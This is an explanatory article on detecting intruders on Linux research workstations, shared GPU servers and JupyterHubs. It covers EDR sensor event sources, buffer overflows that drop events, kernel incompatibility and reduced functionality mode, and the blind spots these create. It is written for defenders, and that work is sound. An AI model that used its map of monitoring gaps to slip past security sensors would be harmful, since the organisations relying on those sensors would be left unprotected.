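# Detecting intruders on Linux research workstations and shared notebook hubs

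## What is a detection blind spot on a research machine?

Intrusion detection means using the records that computers and networks keep to notice when somebody is using a system without permission. A detection blind spot is activity that can't be detected this way, because no software recorded it, the record does not lead to a person, or nothing in the record distinguishes it from normal work. Machine-learning research is prone to blind spots because researchers customise their Linux systems, routinely run code from the internet and copy very large files between machines, and an intruder would do much the same.

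### Where researchers work, and what an intruder wants there

Much machine-learning work happens in notebooks, which are documents that hold text, code and results together. The user runs the code one block (a "cell") at a time, usually from a browser. Jupyter is the best-known notebook program. Researchers run notebooks and do their other work mostly in three settings.

One kind of research machine is the researcher's own Linux workstation. It usually has a single user, who often has administrator rights and changes drivers, packages and sometimes the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that controls processes, files, devices and network access. Intruders are mainly attracted by its credentials, which include SSH keys that open other machines without a password, access tokens for cloud accounts and code repositories, and database passwords in settings files. The workstation also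 holds unpublished code. The Hacker News quotes the security company Sysdig as saying that malware on a data scientist's workstation is worth more than malware on a general-purpose server. Sysdig sells protection against such malware, but its own observations are consistent with the claim. In April 2026 its researchers put vulnerable copies of marimo, a notebook program similar to Jupyter, on the internet as bait. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes an intruder who took planted cloud keys from a settings file in under three minutes and installed nothing.

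A shared GPU development machine is a server with graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Several researchers log in to it over SSH, the standard encrypted remote login. It holds datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Someone who copies a finished model's weights gets most of what the training budget paid for. Intruders may also want the computing time. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), a study of threats to notebooks at supercomputing centres, lists cryptocurrency mining alongside ransomware and data theft. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the San Diego Supercomputer Center tended to start their own notebook servers on the shared login machines, with default settings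 that sent the traffic unencrypted. The centre regards a notebook as a backdoor into the user's account, because anyone with its address and password can run code as that user.

The last setting is a multi-user JupyterHub, a service that logs users in through a web page and starts a separate notebook server for each. It needs access to its users' files, so it puts a whole group's credentials, code and data behind one login page. It also holds its own secrets, such as the key that protects everybody's login cookies. Thomas and colleagues' center did not allow a hub to run with full administrator rights on a login machine with thousands of accounts, because it judged the risk too great.

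The same person often uses all of these in a day. A key on the workstation gives access to the GPU machine, which may mount the same home directory as the hub.

### Sensors, telemetry, alerts and the central log store

Many organisations watch their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on a machine, sends it to a central service and raises alerts. A White House policy memorandum (2021) defines it similarly, as continuous collection of data from workstations, phones and servers combined with automated, rule-based analysis and response. The part that runs on the machine is called the sensor.

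Telemetry means the raw records a sensor collects, such as which program started, when, and under which account. A rule produces an alert when those records meet its conditions. A machine can produce plenty of telemetry and no alerts, either because nothing is wrong or because no rule covers what happened. In the second case, the telemetry is still useful because an investigator can go back to it weeks later.

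A central log store keeps copies of records from many machines and services, so defenders can search them together and an intruder who takes over one machine cannot erase the only copy of its logs. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a 2025 guide from the Australian government and partner agencies, describes two stages. Machines first send their logs to a collection point, and a selection then goes to a SIEM (security information and event management platform), which searches the logs and runs alert rules on them. The guide strongly discourages using the SIEM to store all logs. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, gives a similar warning in its 2026 logging architecture. One reason, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, is that a SIEM may alter records as it takes them in, leaving the altered version as the only lasting copy.

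US federal policy gives a usable minimum standard for logs. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires agencies to collect logs that show the identity behind an operation, the network addresses at both ends, what was read, changed or destroyed, and any change in privileges. Agencies must be able to search these logs for six months and retrieve them for a year. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, but a research group can check its own logs against the same requirements.

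The priorities in general guidance fit research machines less well. More than half of the categories in the Australian guide's EDR list, such as the registry and jump lists, exist only on Windows, and Linux audit logs come second from last in its suggested order of priority. The guide offers this order as a starting point for a typical enterprise network. A group whose most valuable files are on Linux would have to move Linux much higher.

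### One notebook cell, from browser to operating system

Suppose a researcher opens a notebook on a JupyterHub and runs a cell that downloads a data-preparation script with curl, a common command-line download tool, then saves and runs the script. Several components handle this harmless action in turn, and each could keep a record of it.

The browser sends the cell's text in a message over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both ends can send at any time. If the hub uses HTTPS, as it should, the connection is encrypted, so a network monitor can record the two addresses, the time and the amount of data, but none of the code. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* notes that this traffic is a challenge even for Zeek, one of the most capable network monitoring tools.

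The message then reaches a proxy. In JupyterHub's *Technical Overview*, this proxy is the only part of the service that listens on a public network, and it forwards traffic to the user's own notebook server under a path that contains the username. The hub itself, which sits behind the proxy, checked the researcher's password earlier and started the server. Records at this stage can show who logged in, when and from which address, but they do not contain code. The log lines in *PAMAuthenticator Issues*, a June 2026 thread on the Jupyter forum, consist of a time, a request type, a path, an address and a duration. Running a cell does not add even a line like this, because the message travels inside a connection that is already open.

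Next the notebook server passes the message to the notebook kernel, the process that runs a notebook's code (unrelated to the Linux kernel). Jupyter's specification calls this message an "execute_request". It carries the full source text of the cell, and its header has fields for a username, a session and a date. A log at this point would hold more detail than one anywhere else on the path, but standard installations do not keep one for security purposes. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* found that Jupyter's logs mostly track usability and performance, and called for a tracing tool inside the notebook kernel that records users' commands. Even with such a tool, an analyst would still have to check the username in the header against the hub's login record, because the sending program fills it in.

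The notebook kernel has to request a new process from the Linux kernel to run curl. This request is a system call. Curl then makes system calls to open a connection and write a file, and another new process makes more to read the file and run it. A sensor on the machine can record each program, its command line, the process that started it and the account it ran under, but it does not receive the cell as the researcher wrote it.

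The organisation's name server, firewall or web proxy can record which site the machine contacted and how much data came back. These devices attribute the traffic to the machine's address, which all users share on a hub that runs everyone's notebooks on one server.

In the other two settings, the path is shorter and there are fewer records. On a workstation, the browser usually connects directly to a notebook server on the same computer, so there is no hub log, and no traffic crosses the network until curl connects to the outside. On a shared GPU machine, researchers often reach their notebooks through an SSH tunnel, which appears on the network as a single encrypted SSH connection however many cells they run.

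### Three kinds of blind spot

Monitoring can fail on this path because no sensor is working, because the event or the user's name is missing from the record, or because the recorded event looks like normal work. The remedies differ, so a defender has to identify the failure before buying or configuring anything.

**No working sensor.** Some research machines never had a sensor. Sysdig observes that research teams frequently install notebook tools outside the normal security review, and such machines can easily end up without the standard security software too. An installed sensor that has stopped working is harder to notice. Duke University's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)* describes how this happens with Falcon, a widely used EDR product. When a Linux machine runs a kernel that the sensor does not support, the sensor stops processing events and raises no detections, but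 it keeps sending the "heartbeat" messages that indicate its presence. Anyone who checks only for heartbeats will therefore think the machine is protected. In the example above, the download and the script would leave no trace in the EDR service, although the hub and firewall logs would be unaffected. A newer sensor or a supported kernel fixes the problem, but to find it, defenders need to check that each machine is delivering events as well as heartbeats.

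**A missing event or a missing name.** In this kind of blind spot, the sensor works but doesn't receive all the information about an activity. If the researcher's cell had used Python's own functions to download and run the script, the notebook kernel would have done both without starting a new program. The sensor could still record a connection and perhaps a new file, but the Python process responsible might have been running since the morning. A log of the code executed in the kernel would supply the missing details.

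Records can also lack the name of the person who acted. When somebody logs in over SSH, Linux normally attaches a login UID to the session, which stays with every later action even if the person switches to another account. A browser login may not produce one. A browser cookie is not like a login shell session, according to a reply in another Jupyter forum thread, *Disallow simultaneous logins*. JupyterHub used to try to open a proper Linux session for each user through PAM, the modules that Linux programs use to check passwords and set up logins. HTW Dresden's *JupyterHub and Linux PAM* reproduces an error from one university's server, where the module that sets the login UID was refused permission. The developers then switched the feature off by default and conceded in JupyterHub's *Stop opening PAM sessions by default* that it had not been working correctly.

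The damage is limited in the hub's default configuration, where each notebook server runs under its user's system account and the account name still appears in the process records. It is much worse where all notebooks run under one shared account, as they commonly do in containers, or where a user switches to the administrator account. Defenders can then recover the user's name only by matching process records to the hub's log of who started which server and when. The Australian guide's Linux list includes every SSH session start but not notebook logins, so an organisation that follows it exactly could fail to collect the hub log it needs.

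**Some events look like normal work.** The records are complete, down to the person's name, but still don't show whether the event was part of an attack. The researcher's harmless cell is an example. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes bringing tools onto a machine from outside. For Linux, MITRE's *Detect Ingress Tool Transfers via Behavioral Chain* (2025) suggests looking for curl or a similar program that connects to an external site, followed by the appearance of an executable file. The researcher's cell fits that description if the saved script is executable. Many software projects tell people to install their tools with a one-line command that feeds the download straight into an interpreter. A cell that did this would match Elastic's medium-severity alert rule *File Downloaded by Curl/Wget and Piped to Interpreter*.

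Attackers also download scripts from the sites researchers use. Later in April 2026, The Hacker News reported, an intruder who had broken into marimo used curl to fetch a shell script from Hugging Face, where much of the field publishes its models and datasets. A record of that download looks like a researcher's, because it shows the same tool fetching a script from a site the group visits every day. MITRE's rule can be narrowed by tool or file type, but that would not have helped here, and most alerts of this kind will be false because harmless downloads are so much more common. More sensors would only record the same ambiguous event again. The attack became easier to distinguish after the download, when the script installed a program under the name of a legitimate AI tool and set it to start again automatically, which a data-preparation script has little reason to do.

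## How does a security sensor see activity on Linux?

Security sensors collect most of their telemetry from the Linux kernel, because programs must go through it to start other programs, open files and use the network. The code that collects events passes them to an agent, an ordinary background program that adds details and sends them to the central service. According to Outflank's *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux* (2024), nearly all EDR agents collect login attempts, the start and end of processes, file activity and network traffic. Sensors collect these events in different ways, and many of a sensor's blind spots depend on its method.

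### Sources of events in the kernel

The Linux kernel's audit system records activity that matches rules loaded by an administrator or a security product. These rules name system calls, files or users. The kernel gathers details while it handles a system call and, when the call finishes, writes a record if a rule matches. The record includes the login UID if the session has one. Audit does not record activity outside these rules, or the contents of files and network traffic. Red Canary, which sells a Linux sensor, notes in *Process Telemetry Data Sources* that audit also lacks file hashes, the short fingerprints that identify a file's contents. It adds that one event can span several records, which software must then piece together.

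Once any audit rule about system calls is in place, the kernel does extra work on every system call, including those that no rule covers. Microsoft has stopped supporting audit as an event source for its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, and has moved to eBPF. Microsoft lists benefits including less overhead when monitoring file opens and reads, and fewer conflicts between applications that load rules into the same audit system, but it gives no measurements. Fournier's *Hardening eBPF for runtime security* also says that eBPF generally has less overhead than audit. Fournier works for Datadog, a monitoring company that considered nearly all of the kernel's event sources before building its own security product on eBPF.

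Netlink is a messaging channel between the kernel and ordinary programs. When a sensor's documentation lists netlink as an event source, it usually means a feature that sends a short message whenever a process starts, runs a new program, exits or changes its user ID. The kernel functions that handle those events send the messages, which are small enough to add little overhead. They contain little more than process numbers, so the sensor has to look up the command line in /proc, the directory where Linux describes running processes, and a very short-lived process may be gone by then. The messages also leave out most of what a process does. Defender falls back to netlink when eBPF is unavailable, and Microsoft warns that Defender then still receives process events but not network socket events or file events such as renaming and deletion.

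A sensor can watch files with fanotify. The sensor marks a directory or a whole mounted file system, and the kernel notifies it when a program opens, reads, changes or closes a file there. Fanotify can also hold a program's request until the sensor approves it, which is useful for virus scanning but delays every such request. A training job that opens a million small image files could be delayed a million times. Fanotify doesn't report network connections or reads through memory mapping, in which a program treats a file as part of its own memory. Many machine-learning tools load datasets and weights this way. The kernel still reports that the program opened the file, so rules about sensitive files should rely on opens.

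A loadable kernel module is code that becomes part of the running kernel, as graphics drivers usually do. It can intercept almost any kernel function, so a security module could in principle record everything that the other sources do. The main drawback is that a mistake in a module can crash the whole machine. Fournier says infrastructure teams are understandably hesitant to run custom modules in production. A module must also match the kernel, so it may stop loading when a researcher installs a different kernel.

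eBPF gives a sensor much of the same reach with fewer risks. The sensor supplies small programs, and a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each one before accepting it. The verifier rejects a program that might loop forever or write to memory unsafely. The sensor then attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's code where the program will run every time. A hook can be the start of a system call, a marker that kernel developers placed there for monitoring, or the beginning of some other kernel function. With enough hooks, one sensor can record processes, files and connections, including those inside containers, which are isolated environments that share the machine's Linux kernel. Datadog chose eBPF partly for this breadth, since it would have had to combine several older tools to get the same coverage.

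How much eBPF slows a machine depends on which hooks it uses. Fournier reports that hooks on all system calls could reduce the rate at which production servers accepted connections. An eBPF program can also hang a machine even though the verifier has approved it. Microsoft warns that Defender's eBPF sensor does this on two Oracle Linux kernels. An eBPF program can miss details even of an event it records. It can't wait for the kernel to fetch data from disk, so if the memory holding a file name has been moved to disk, the attempt to read the name fails silently. Datadog avoids this problem by taking file paths from the kernel's own data structures.

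Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks are points where the kernel checks whether to allow an operation, such as opening a file or making a connection. SELinux and AppArmor, which enforce access rules on many Linux systems, use these hooks. Since kernel version 5.7, eBPF programs can also attach to them if the system has that option enabled. Bombini, an open-source security agent, collects process, file and network events this way. By the time the kernel reaches an LSM hook, it has already identified the file or address involved, so the sensor doesn't have to reconstruct this from the system call. LSM hooks can also cover some kernel interfaces that bypass sensors watching only ordinary system calls, because the hooks are deeper in the kernel. An attached program adds a little work to every check, and since it can refuse an operation, a mistake in it can block legitimate work. The record doesn't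 include the outcome, because the hook runs before the operation, which may still fail.

### From a system call to an alert

Suppose a notebook cell starts a Python script that reads the user's SSH private key and then connects to a server outside the organisation. The defenders have a rule that raises an alert when any process other than an SSH program does both.

To start the script, the notebook kernel makes a system call that copies its own process. The copy then calls execve, which replaces the copy with the new program. The execve call includes the program's path and arguments. The Linux kernel finds the file, checks whether this user may run it, and loads it. An audit rule for execve produces its records as the call finishes, while an eBPF program can record the event at several points during the call. The sensor then has the time, the account, the command line and the process that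 started the script.

Next, the script makes a system call to open the key. The kernel finds the file, checks permissions, and returns a small number that stands for the open file. Later read calls contain this number but not the file's name, and there may be thousands of them, so sensors generally record the opening instead of each read. Even recording only openings can produce more data than a vendor wants to collect. Trend Micro lists process starts, new files and outbound connections among the events its Linux agent collects by default, but file opens require a "hypersensitive mode". Without that mode, the sensor would work as designed but never report the event that the defenders' rule depends on.

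The script then creates a socket, which is its end of a network connection, and makes a system call that gives the destination's address and port. A sensor can link the connection to a process and an account, which a firewall normally can't do. The record usually contains a numeric address instead of the server's name, because the script looked up the name in a separate step. Some sensors can also record lookups, and Elastic's has offered this as an option since version 9.3.0, according to Aegrah (2026), in *[Update] EDR Telemetry for Linux*. The record doesn't include the data the script sent. Some GPU clusters also have network hardware that moves data without passing it through the kernel.

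At each of these steps, the collecting code puts a record in a buffer, a reserved area of memory. The agent reads the record, adds details such as the file's hash or the parent's command line, discards whatever its filters exclude, and sends the rest to the central service. Red Canary's *System and Network requirements for Linux EDR* specifies port 443, which encrypted web traffic also uses. A firewall that blocks the sensor's connection would cut off its telemetry. The service stores each event and tests it against the rules. The rule in this example requires that the same process opened the key and made the connection. Linux reuses the numbers of finished processes, so the service needs another detail, such as the start time, to identify the process. If the events match the rule, the service raises an alert that names the account and shows that the process came from a notebook.

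Kostas Tsialemis, who founded a public comparison of EDR products, says in Anvilogic's *What Your EDR Doesn’t See...Kostas Drops Receipts from the Telemetry Trenches* that vendors store telemetry for only 7 to 14 days by default. An organisation that wants to look further back has to export the telemetry to its own storage.

### How full buffers lose events

The buffer between the kernel and the agent has a fixed size. If events arrive faster than the agent can read them, the buffer fills and the kernel discards some events. Suppose *a* events arrive each second, the agent reads *b* of them, and the buffer has room for *N*. When *a* is larger than *b*, an empty buffer fills in *N*/(*a* − *b*) seconds. After that, the share of events lost is 1 − *b*/*a*.

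In a hypothetical example, 50,000 events arrive each second at an agent that can read 30,000, and the buffer holds 10,000. The buffer fills in half a second, after which the sensor loses 40 per cent of events. A buffer ten times as large would fill in five seconds, with the same losses afterwards. Larger buffers therefore help with short bursts, but not with a training job that opens files at this rate all afternoon.

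Microsoft's sample output for a Defender troubleshooting command lists about 1.7 million system calls of one type in 20 seconds, or roughly 85,000 a second. The calls most likely came from a stress-testing tool running at the time, so the figure is not typical. But machine learning also produces heavy bursts of events when dozens of processes load small files in parallel.

Events can also arrive in the wrong order. Fournier explains that many processor cores can write to an eBPF buffer at once, but only one can read from it. Under heavy load, the agent may receive the event for a file being opened before the event that identifies the program the process is running, and may then attribute the access to the wrong program. If a process start event is lost and Linux has reused the process number, the agent may also give the new process the details of an old one. In the example above, either error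 could make the script look like an SSH program, which the rule exempts.

A sensor can lose some events before they reach the buffer. Sensors often keep a table of running processes inside the kernel, and if old entries fill it, the sensor can't add new ones. The kernel also limits how many hooks of certain kinds can be active at once and silently skips the rest.

Datadog's main remedy is to filter events inside the kernel, where its default rules let it drop up to 95 per cent of them before they reach the agent. The agent also holds events for a few milliseconds to sort them, and checks a process against /proc when its details don't match. Investigators can't recover events discarded by the filter, even if somebody later writes a rule that would have caught them.

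Defenders can at least detect that events were lost. The audit system counts the records it loses, and fanotify adds a marker to its queue when the queue overflows, but neither identifies the missing events. If the organisation collects these counts and markers along with the telemetry, an investigator can tell whether an hour with few recorded events was quiet or the system was overloaded.

### Why one eBPF sensor covers kernels unevenly

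An eBPF sensor can record different things on different kernels, even if its vendor describes it as a single product. Datadog supports kernels from version 4.15 onwards, and the newest was 6.18 when Fournier wrote. The sensor can run into several problems across that range.

A hook can fail to attach because the function it targets doesn't exist separately in the running kernel. Kernel developers rename and remove functions, and the compiler may merge a small function into the one that calls it. Even kernels with similar version numbers can differ in this way, since distributors apply their own patches and settings. The verifier may also reject the program. Kernels before 5.2 allow a program only 4,096 instructions, while kernels from 5.2 onward allow a million, so a program written for a new kernel may be too long for an old one.

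A program can also load and attach successfully but read the wrong data, because kernel data structures change between versions. The field that holds the process number, for example, may move. Datadog mostly relies on CO-RE ("compile once, run everywhere"), which adjusts the field positions when the program loads. Some kernels don't fully support CO-RE, and on those the sensor must work out the positions at run time or use a table that Datadog prepared in advance.

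A kernel's version number doesn't reliably show whether a sensor can use eBPF. Red Canary requires at least version 4.14 for eBPF on Intel and AMD machines, but accepts some Red Hat kernels numbered 3.10 because Red Hat has added eBPF support to them. On ARM processors, the minimum is 5.8.

Vendors also handle partial failure differently. Datadog's security product gives an error and does not start unless a minimum set of eBPF programs loads and attaches. Tests at startup then report its actual coverage to the central service. Defender falls back to netlink when eBPF fails, so a machine can keep sending process events after losing most of its file and network telemetry. A product that doesn't start is easier to notice, but it leaves the machine without any of its coverage. Administrators can find machines using Defender's fallback by searching the central portal for each machine's eBPF status.

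A sensor that supports the kernel may still conflict with other software on the machine. In 2022 Datadog's agent conflicted with Cilium, a program that manages networking between containers and also uses eBPF. Datadog's agent sometimes took an identifier that Cilium always uses, and Cilium then replaced Datadog's network filter with its own. The agent's cleanup code mishandled the change and deleted Cilium's filters, which cut containers off from the network. Datadog has a product to sell, but it is describing its own outages, so its account is fairly good evidence of how eBPF sensors fail. A research group that runs its notebook hub in containers should test a new sensor with its networking software before deploying it.

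### Why Python work appears only as "python"

Process records are most informative when each task runs as a separate program. An administrator who copies, compresses and uploads a file with three command-line tools leaves three process records, each with its own command line. A Python program can do all three steps inside one process, and the process record then shows only that somebody ran Python.

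Process records are even less informative for notebooks. When Jupyter starts a Python notebook kernel, the command line typically names Python, a standard launcher and a connection settings file, but not the notebook. The kernel receives the code in the cells later, as messages. If one user spent the day training a model and another collected every access token in a shared directory, their process records would look the same apart from the account and the time. The program's hash would also be the same, because both users are running the same legitimate copy of Python.

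Scripts that run from a file leave somewhat more information. A script's first line can name its interpreter, the program that runs it, which the kernel then starts. According to Fournier, most eBPF monitoring products record the script's path in this case but not the interpreter, so a rule that looks for Python can miss the event. Datadog collects both. Red Canary has added "scriptload" events to its sensor, which Bogle presents in *Look beyond processes with Linux EDR* as a way to see more than process records. These events are less useful for a notebook cell, which needn't exist as a script file.

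File and network events can narrow the gap by showing that a Python process opened a private key or connected to an unfamiliar server. They don't show what the code did with the data in between, because calculations inside the process require no system calls. Seeing that requires a record from inside the notebook kernel or from Python itself, which has audit hooks. File events are therefore more useful on research machines than many vendors' default settings imply. If collecting every file open uses too many resources, a group can start with the directories that hold keys, tokens and model weights.

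### Comparing what products collect

Tsialemis's comparison, the EDR Telemetry Project, publishes tables of the events that each product collects. Aegrah (2026), in *[Proposal] New Linux telemetry categories*, proposed adding four event types to the 30 already in the Linux table. A product gets 1 point for each event type it collects, 0.5 if it does so partially or only through the system's own event logs, and 0 otherwise. The project then weights the points by importance. For example, loading a driver into the kernel has a weight of 1, while a record of the agent itself starting has a weight of 0.2.

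An event type that the customer has to switch on earns the full point, so the totals show what a product can collect, which may be more than it collects after a standard installation. An event type scores zero if the product doesn't collect it, but also if the vendor has not yet responded about it. *Initial Coverage for Cortex XDR Agent on Linux*, submitted by blb142857, proposed a first Linux entry for that product, much of it based on the vendor's documentation. The maintainer replied in January 2026 that documentation alone was insufficient and that those items would remain at "No" until somebody supplied screenshots or sample events. This requirement makes the positive entries more trustworthy, but a low score may only mean that nobody has supplied the evidence.

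The published scores are close together. Uptycs' *Linux EDR Best Practices* (2025) reproduces the top of the Linux ranking, with Uptycs at 15.60, SentinelOne at 14.60, Microsoft at 13.70 and CrowdStrike, the maker of Falcon, at 13.60. Uptycs sells the product in first place, and dates the result to April 30, 2025 on its page about the ranking. By December 1, 2025, Uptycs was still first, with 17.30. A single important event type can account for a one-point gap, and the 0.1 points between Microsoft and CrowdStrike are half the credit for recording that the agent has started. Uptycs lists several categories, including process tampering, that customers have to enable themselves. The ranking may have changed since December 2025, because vendors keep submitting evidence. In May 2026, Aegrah proposed four more event types for Elastic's Linux sensor.

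*Why the EDR Telemetry Project is Misleading*, a post on the security blog Magonia, argues that a product can get full credit in the scores for collecting an event even if customers can't write an alert rule on it. According to the post, its main example, CrowdStrike, allowed custom rules on only four of the event types in the table, and analysts could search the others only by hand or after an incident. Customers could pay extra to export the raw events and write rules elsewhere. The post would give full marks only for events that analysts can use for both detection and response.

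Magonia's *EDR Telemetry Project Criticism Author Response* reports Tsialemis's answer that the project had only ever been about telemetry, not detection. He also objected that Magonia had only anecdotal evidence that many companies add a second sensor to CrowdStrike, and Magonia agreed. The project's description supports his main point, as it says that the data do not reflect a product's ability to detect or prevent attacks. But its launch announcement, which Magonia quotes, said that users could build custom detection rules with the data. In March 2026, Magonia's *EDR Telemetry Project* found that the project's website encouraged visitors to "validate detection logic" and that the disclaimers appeared only on GitHub.

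The score is still useful for the narrower purpose Tsialemis describes, although Magonia is right about its limits. An investigator needs a record of which files a notebook process opened, even if no rule could have raised an alert at the time. A team that wants its own alert for a Python process reading an SSH key also has to ask the vendor whether customers can write rules on Linux file-open events. Magonia's clearest example of an event they could not use concerned Windows, so it doesn't settle the question for Linux. Tsialemis includes support for custom detection logic among the features engineers should compare before they choose a product.

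## Why do custom Linux machines lose coverage?

A sensor can collect the events its vendor advertises only if it works with the machine's Linux kernel. Vendors test their sensors on a limited set of distributions, which are packaged versions of Linux such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), and on the kernels that come with them. Researchers often go outside that set when they install a newer kernel for a new graphics card, compile one with different options, or buy a machine whose manufacturer has already modified the system. The sensor may then stop collecting events or crash the machine, and administrators who have been through a crash may decide to do without a sensor.

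### Reduced functionality mode

On Linux, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor can run in kernel mode, where it loads its own kernel module, or in user mode, where it relies on eBPF. According to Duke University, the sensor enters reduced functionality mode (RFM) when kernel mode doesn't support the running kernel and the machine doesn't meet the requirements for user mode. RFM is a safety measure, because a sensor that hooks into an unfamiliar kernel could crash it. The sensor can enter RFM at installation or much later, when a kernel update takes effect.

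Suppose a shared GPU machine installs updates overnight and restarts with a kernel that Falcon doesn't support. The sensor then enters reduced functionality mode (RFM) and sends only heartbeats, which still make the machine look protected. If an intruder logs in with a stolen SSH key and opens the group's checkpoints, the EDR service receives no record of it. Recording resumes when an administrator later upgrades the sensor, but nobody can recover the activity from the missing days because the sensor never collected it. Duke University's *Troubleshooting the CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor for Linux* describes machines in RFM as "unprotected by Falcon" and tells administrators to check for it regularly.

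An administrator who knows RFM from Windows could badly underestimate its effect on Linux, because it is much milder on Windows. There, the sensor disconnects from some parts of the kernel, which disables some detection patterns and a small number of preventions, but it still monitors the system, reports events and raises alerts. CrowdStrike usually certifies a Windows update within 48 hours and then sends the sensor a file that restores full functionality. For new long-term Linux kernels, Duke's guidance says only that CrowdStrike adds support as quickly as possible.

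Other products can also appear healthy while collecting nothing. Red Canary's *How to restart the Microsoft Defender for Endpoint sensor Linux* covers machines where Defender still checks in but no telemetry arrives. The cause is a service that may hang after a system update, and a restart fixes it.

### What vendors promise for customised systems

Microsoft supports Defender only on a published list of distributions. The list goes up to Ubuntu 24.04 and Fedora 42, so a researcher who installs a newer release is outside it. Customers can run Defender on a customised system derived from a listed distribution, but they have to test it themselves. If something goes wrong, they may have to reproduce the fault on an unmodified distribution, and Microsoft might not investigate further if they can't. A fault that depends on a research group's custom kernel will not appear on the standard one, so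 the group would probably have to fix it without Microsoft's help.

Check Point's *Linux Kernel Support* is stricter and limits support to the general-purpose kernels that standard distributions install by default. It excludes kernels that are custom-compiled, built for appliances, desktops or gaming, or taken from community sources such as ELRepo, which offers newer kernels for RHEL. Many research workstations would fall under at least one of these exclusions.

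Neither a vendor's support list nor the distributor's support guarantees that the sensor will run. Red Hat's *CrowdStrike Agent Operating in a Reduced Functionality Mode* describes machines with an edition of RHEL for SAP's business software. Red Hat fully supported these systems, but CrowdStrike's console reported an unsupported kernel, reduced functionality mode (RFM), or both. Administrators therefore need to check the exact kernel with both the sensor vendor and the distributor.

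The operating systems that come with GPU machines are less certain to lose coverage. NVIDIA sells its DGX computers with DGX OS, a modified version of Ubuntu. NVIDIA's *DGX Software Stack* lists packages that load or build extra kernel modules for storage and networking. The kernel can differ too. In *DGX Spark Mini*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes a small DGX machine that runs Ubuntu 24.04 for ARM processors with an NVIDIA kernel, version 6.17.0-1008.

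Microsoft lists Ubuntu 24.04 for ARM but doesn't mention DGX OS. Under Microsoft's terms, this machine would probably count as a customised system, so Defender might work, but the buyer would have to test it. Check Point's wording appears to exclude the machine because its kernel isn't Ubuntu's default. A group that plans to buy DGX machines should ask its sensor vendor to confirm in writing whether it supports the exact kernel. The group could also avoid DGX OS by using standard RHEL 10, which is on Microsoft's list and for which NVIDIA (2026) provides a version of the DGX software. Support would then be more certain, although the sensor vendor may not have tested NVIDIA's added drivers.

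### Shared file systems

Research groups usually keep datasets and checkpoints on file systems that many machines share over a network. Defender's real-time protection, which checks files as programs use them, covers only some of these file systems. It covers versions 3 and 4 of NFS, a long-established way for Linux machines to share files. Microsoft lists others only for custom scans, which an administrator starts or schedules for chosen locations. These include Lustre (which many supercomputing centres use for large datasets), GlusterFS, AFS, Windows file shares, SSHFS (which makes a remote directory available over SSH) and several tools that present cloud storage as a local directory. Defender can therefore miss a malicious file on Lustre until the next custom scan, and scanning a very large file system takes a long time.

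Microsoft warns that scanning an NFS version 3 share can fail unless the storage server uses the no_root_squash option, which lets a connected machine's administrator act as administrator on the shared files. Many researchers have administrator rights on their workstations, so an intruder who took over one could read or change everybody's files on the share. It would be safer to allow the option for only one well-protected machine and scan from there.

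Microsoft's list concerns the scanning of file contents. Defender can still record program starts and network connections wherever the program is stored, even on a filesystem missing from the list. When a program stored on Lustre runs, the local kernel handles both the execve call that starts it and any connections it makes. It is unclear from Microsoft's list whether Defender also records file events on Lustre, such as renaming or deletion. An administrator can find out by renaming a harmless test file and searching for the event. Scanning would do little against the theft of a model anyway, because a checkpoint isn't malware.

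A sensor also records only the shared storage access that goes through its own machine. If ten machines use the same file system and one has no working sensor, someone can read every checkpoint through that machine without leaving a record on the other nine. The storage system's access log, if it keeps one, would cover all ten.

### Crashes and failed updates

Administrators have good reason to be cautious about sensors. *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux* (Simpson, 2025) describes kernel panics, which are crashes that stop the whole machine, on servers running Rocky Linux 9. They occurred when Falcon's kernel module intercepted container software starting a program. In the trace of one typical crash, 23 of the 50 function calls belonged to Falcon and none belonged to the hardware drivers that Simpson checked. Containers make this crash more likely because they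 start programs often. A notebook hub that gives each user a container would run the same risk.

Sensors that use eBPF can also crash a machine. Red Hat documents a panic on RHEL 9.4 while Falcon was loading an eBPF program. The trace leads into the kernel's verifier, so the kernel was probably at fault. In *Crowdstrike*, a Rocky Linux forum thread about freezes after the upgrade to version 9.4, one administrator found no log of the panic and confirmed the cause only by uninstalling Falcon. The administrator also passed on the workaround of switching Falcon from eBPF to its kernel module. Simpson's crashes a year later came from that module, so neither mode is always safer.

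Other vendors have had similar problems. Broadcom's *Kernel Panic After Upgrade of the Linux Kernel to RHEL 9.7* warns that machines may crash while Symantec Endpoint Protection updates its kernel module. Microsoft says the kernel may panic when Defender's eBPF sensor runs on RHEL 8.1 with SAP software.

An administrator may also struggle to find someone who will investigate a crash. Blank (2024), who helps maintain Debian's kernel, closed a report of kernel panics on Debian (*Bug#1069642*) after a user wrote that the affected machines ran Falcon, and told the reporters not to come back with machines in that state. Microsoft does not promise to investigate faults on customised systems, so a group that combines its own kernel with a commercial sensor might get no help from either the kernel's maintainers or the sensor's vendor.

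Sometimes an update only stops the sensor from working. Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Linux Sensor reporting 'Error (Contact support)' on RHEL 9.8* describes an eBPF program that failed to load on the new kernel. The sensor then showed an error in the console or went into bypass mode until customers installed version 2.16.3. IBM reports a fault in the eBPF component of its QRadar EDR product on certain 4.18 and 4.19 kernels. These include standard kernels from Debian, Red Hat and Oracle, so even machines that nobody has customised can lose coverage.

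A failure can also affect a single function, which makes it harder to notice. Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10* explains that changes to the verifier in RHEL 9.6 and RHEL 10 stopped older versions of Falcon from isolating a machine from the network. Defenders use isolation to contain an intruder, so unless they test it, they might discover this fault only during an attack.

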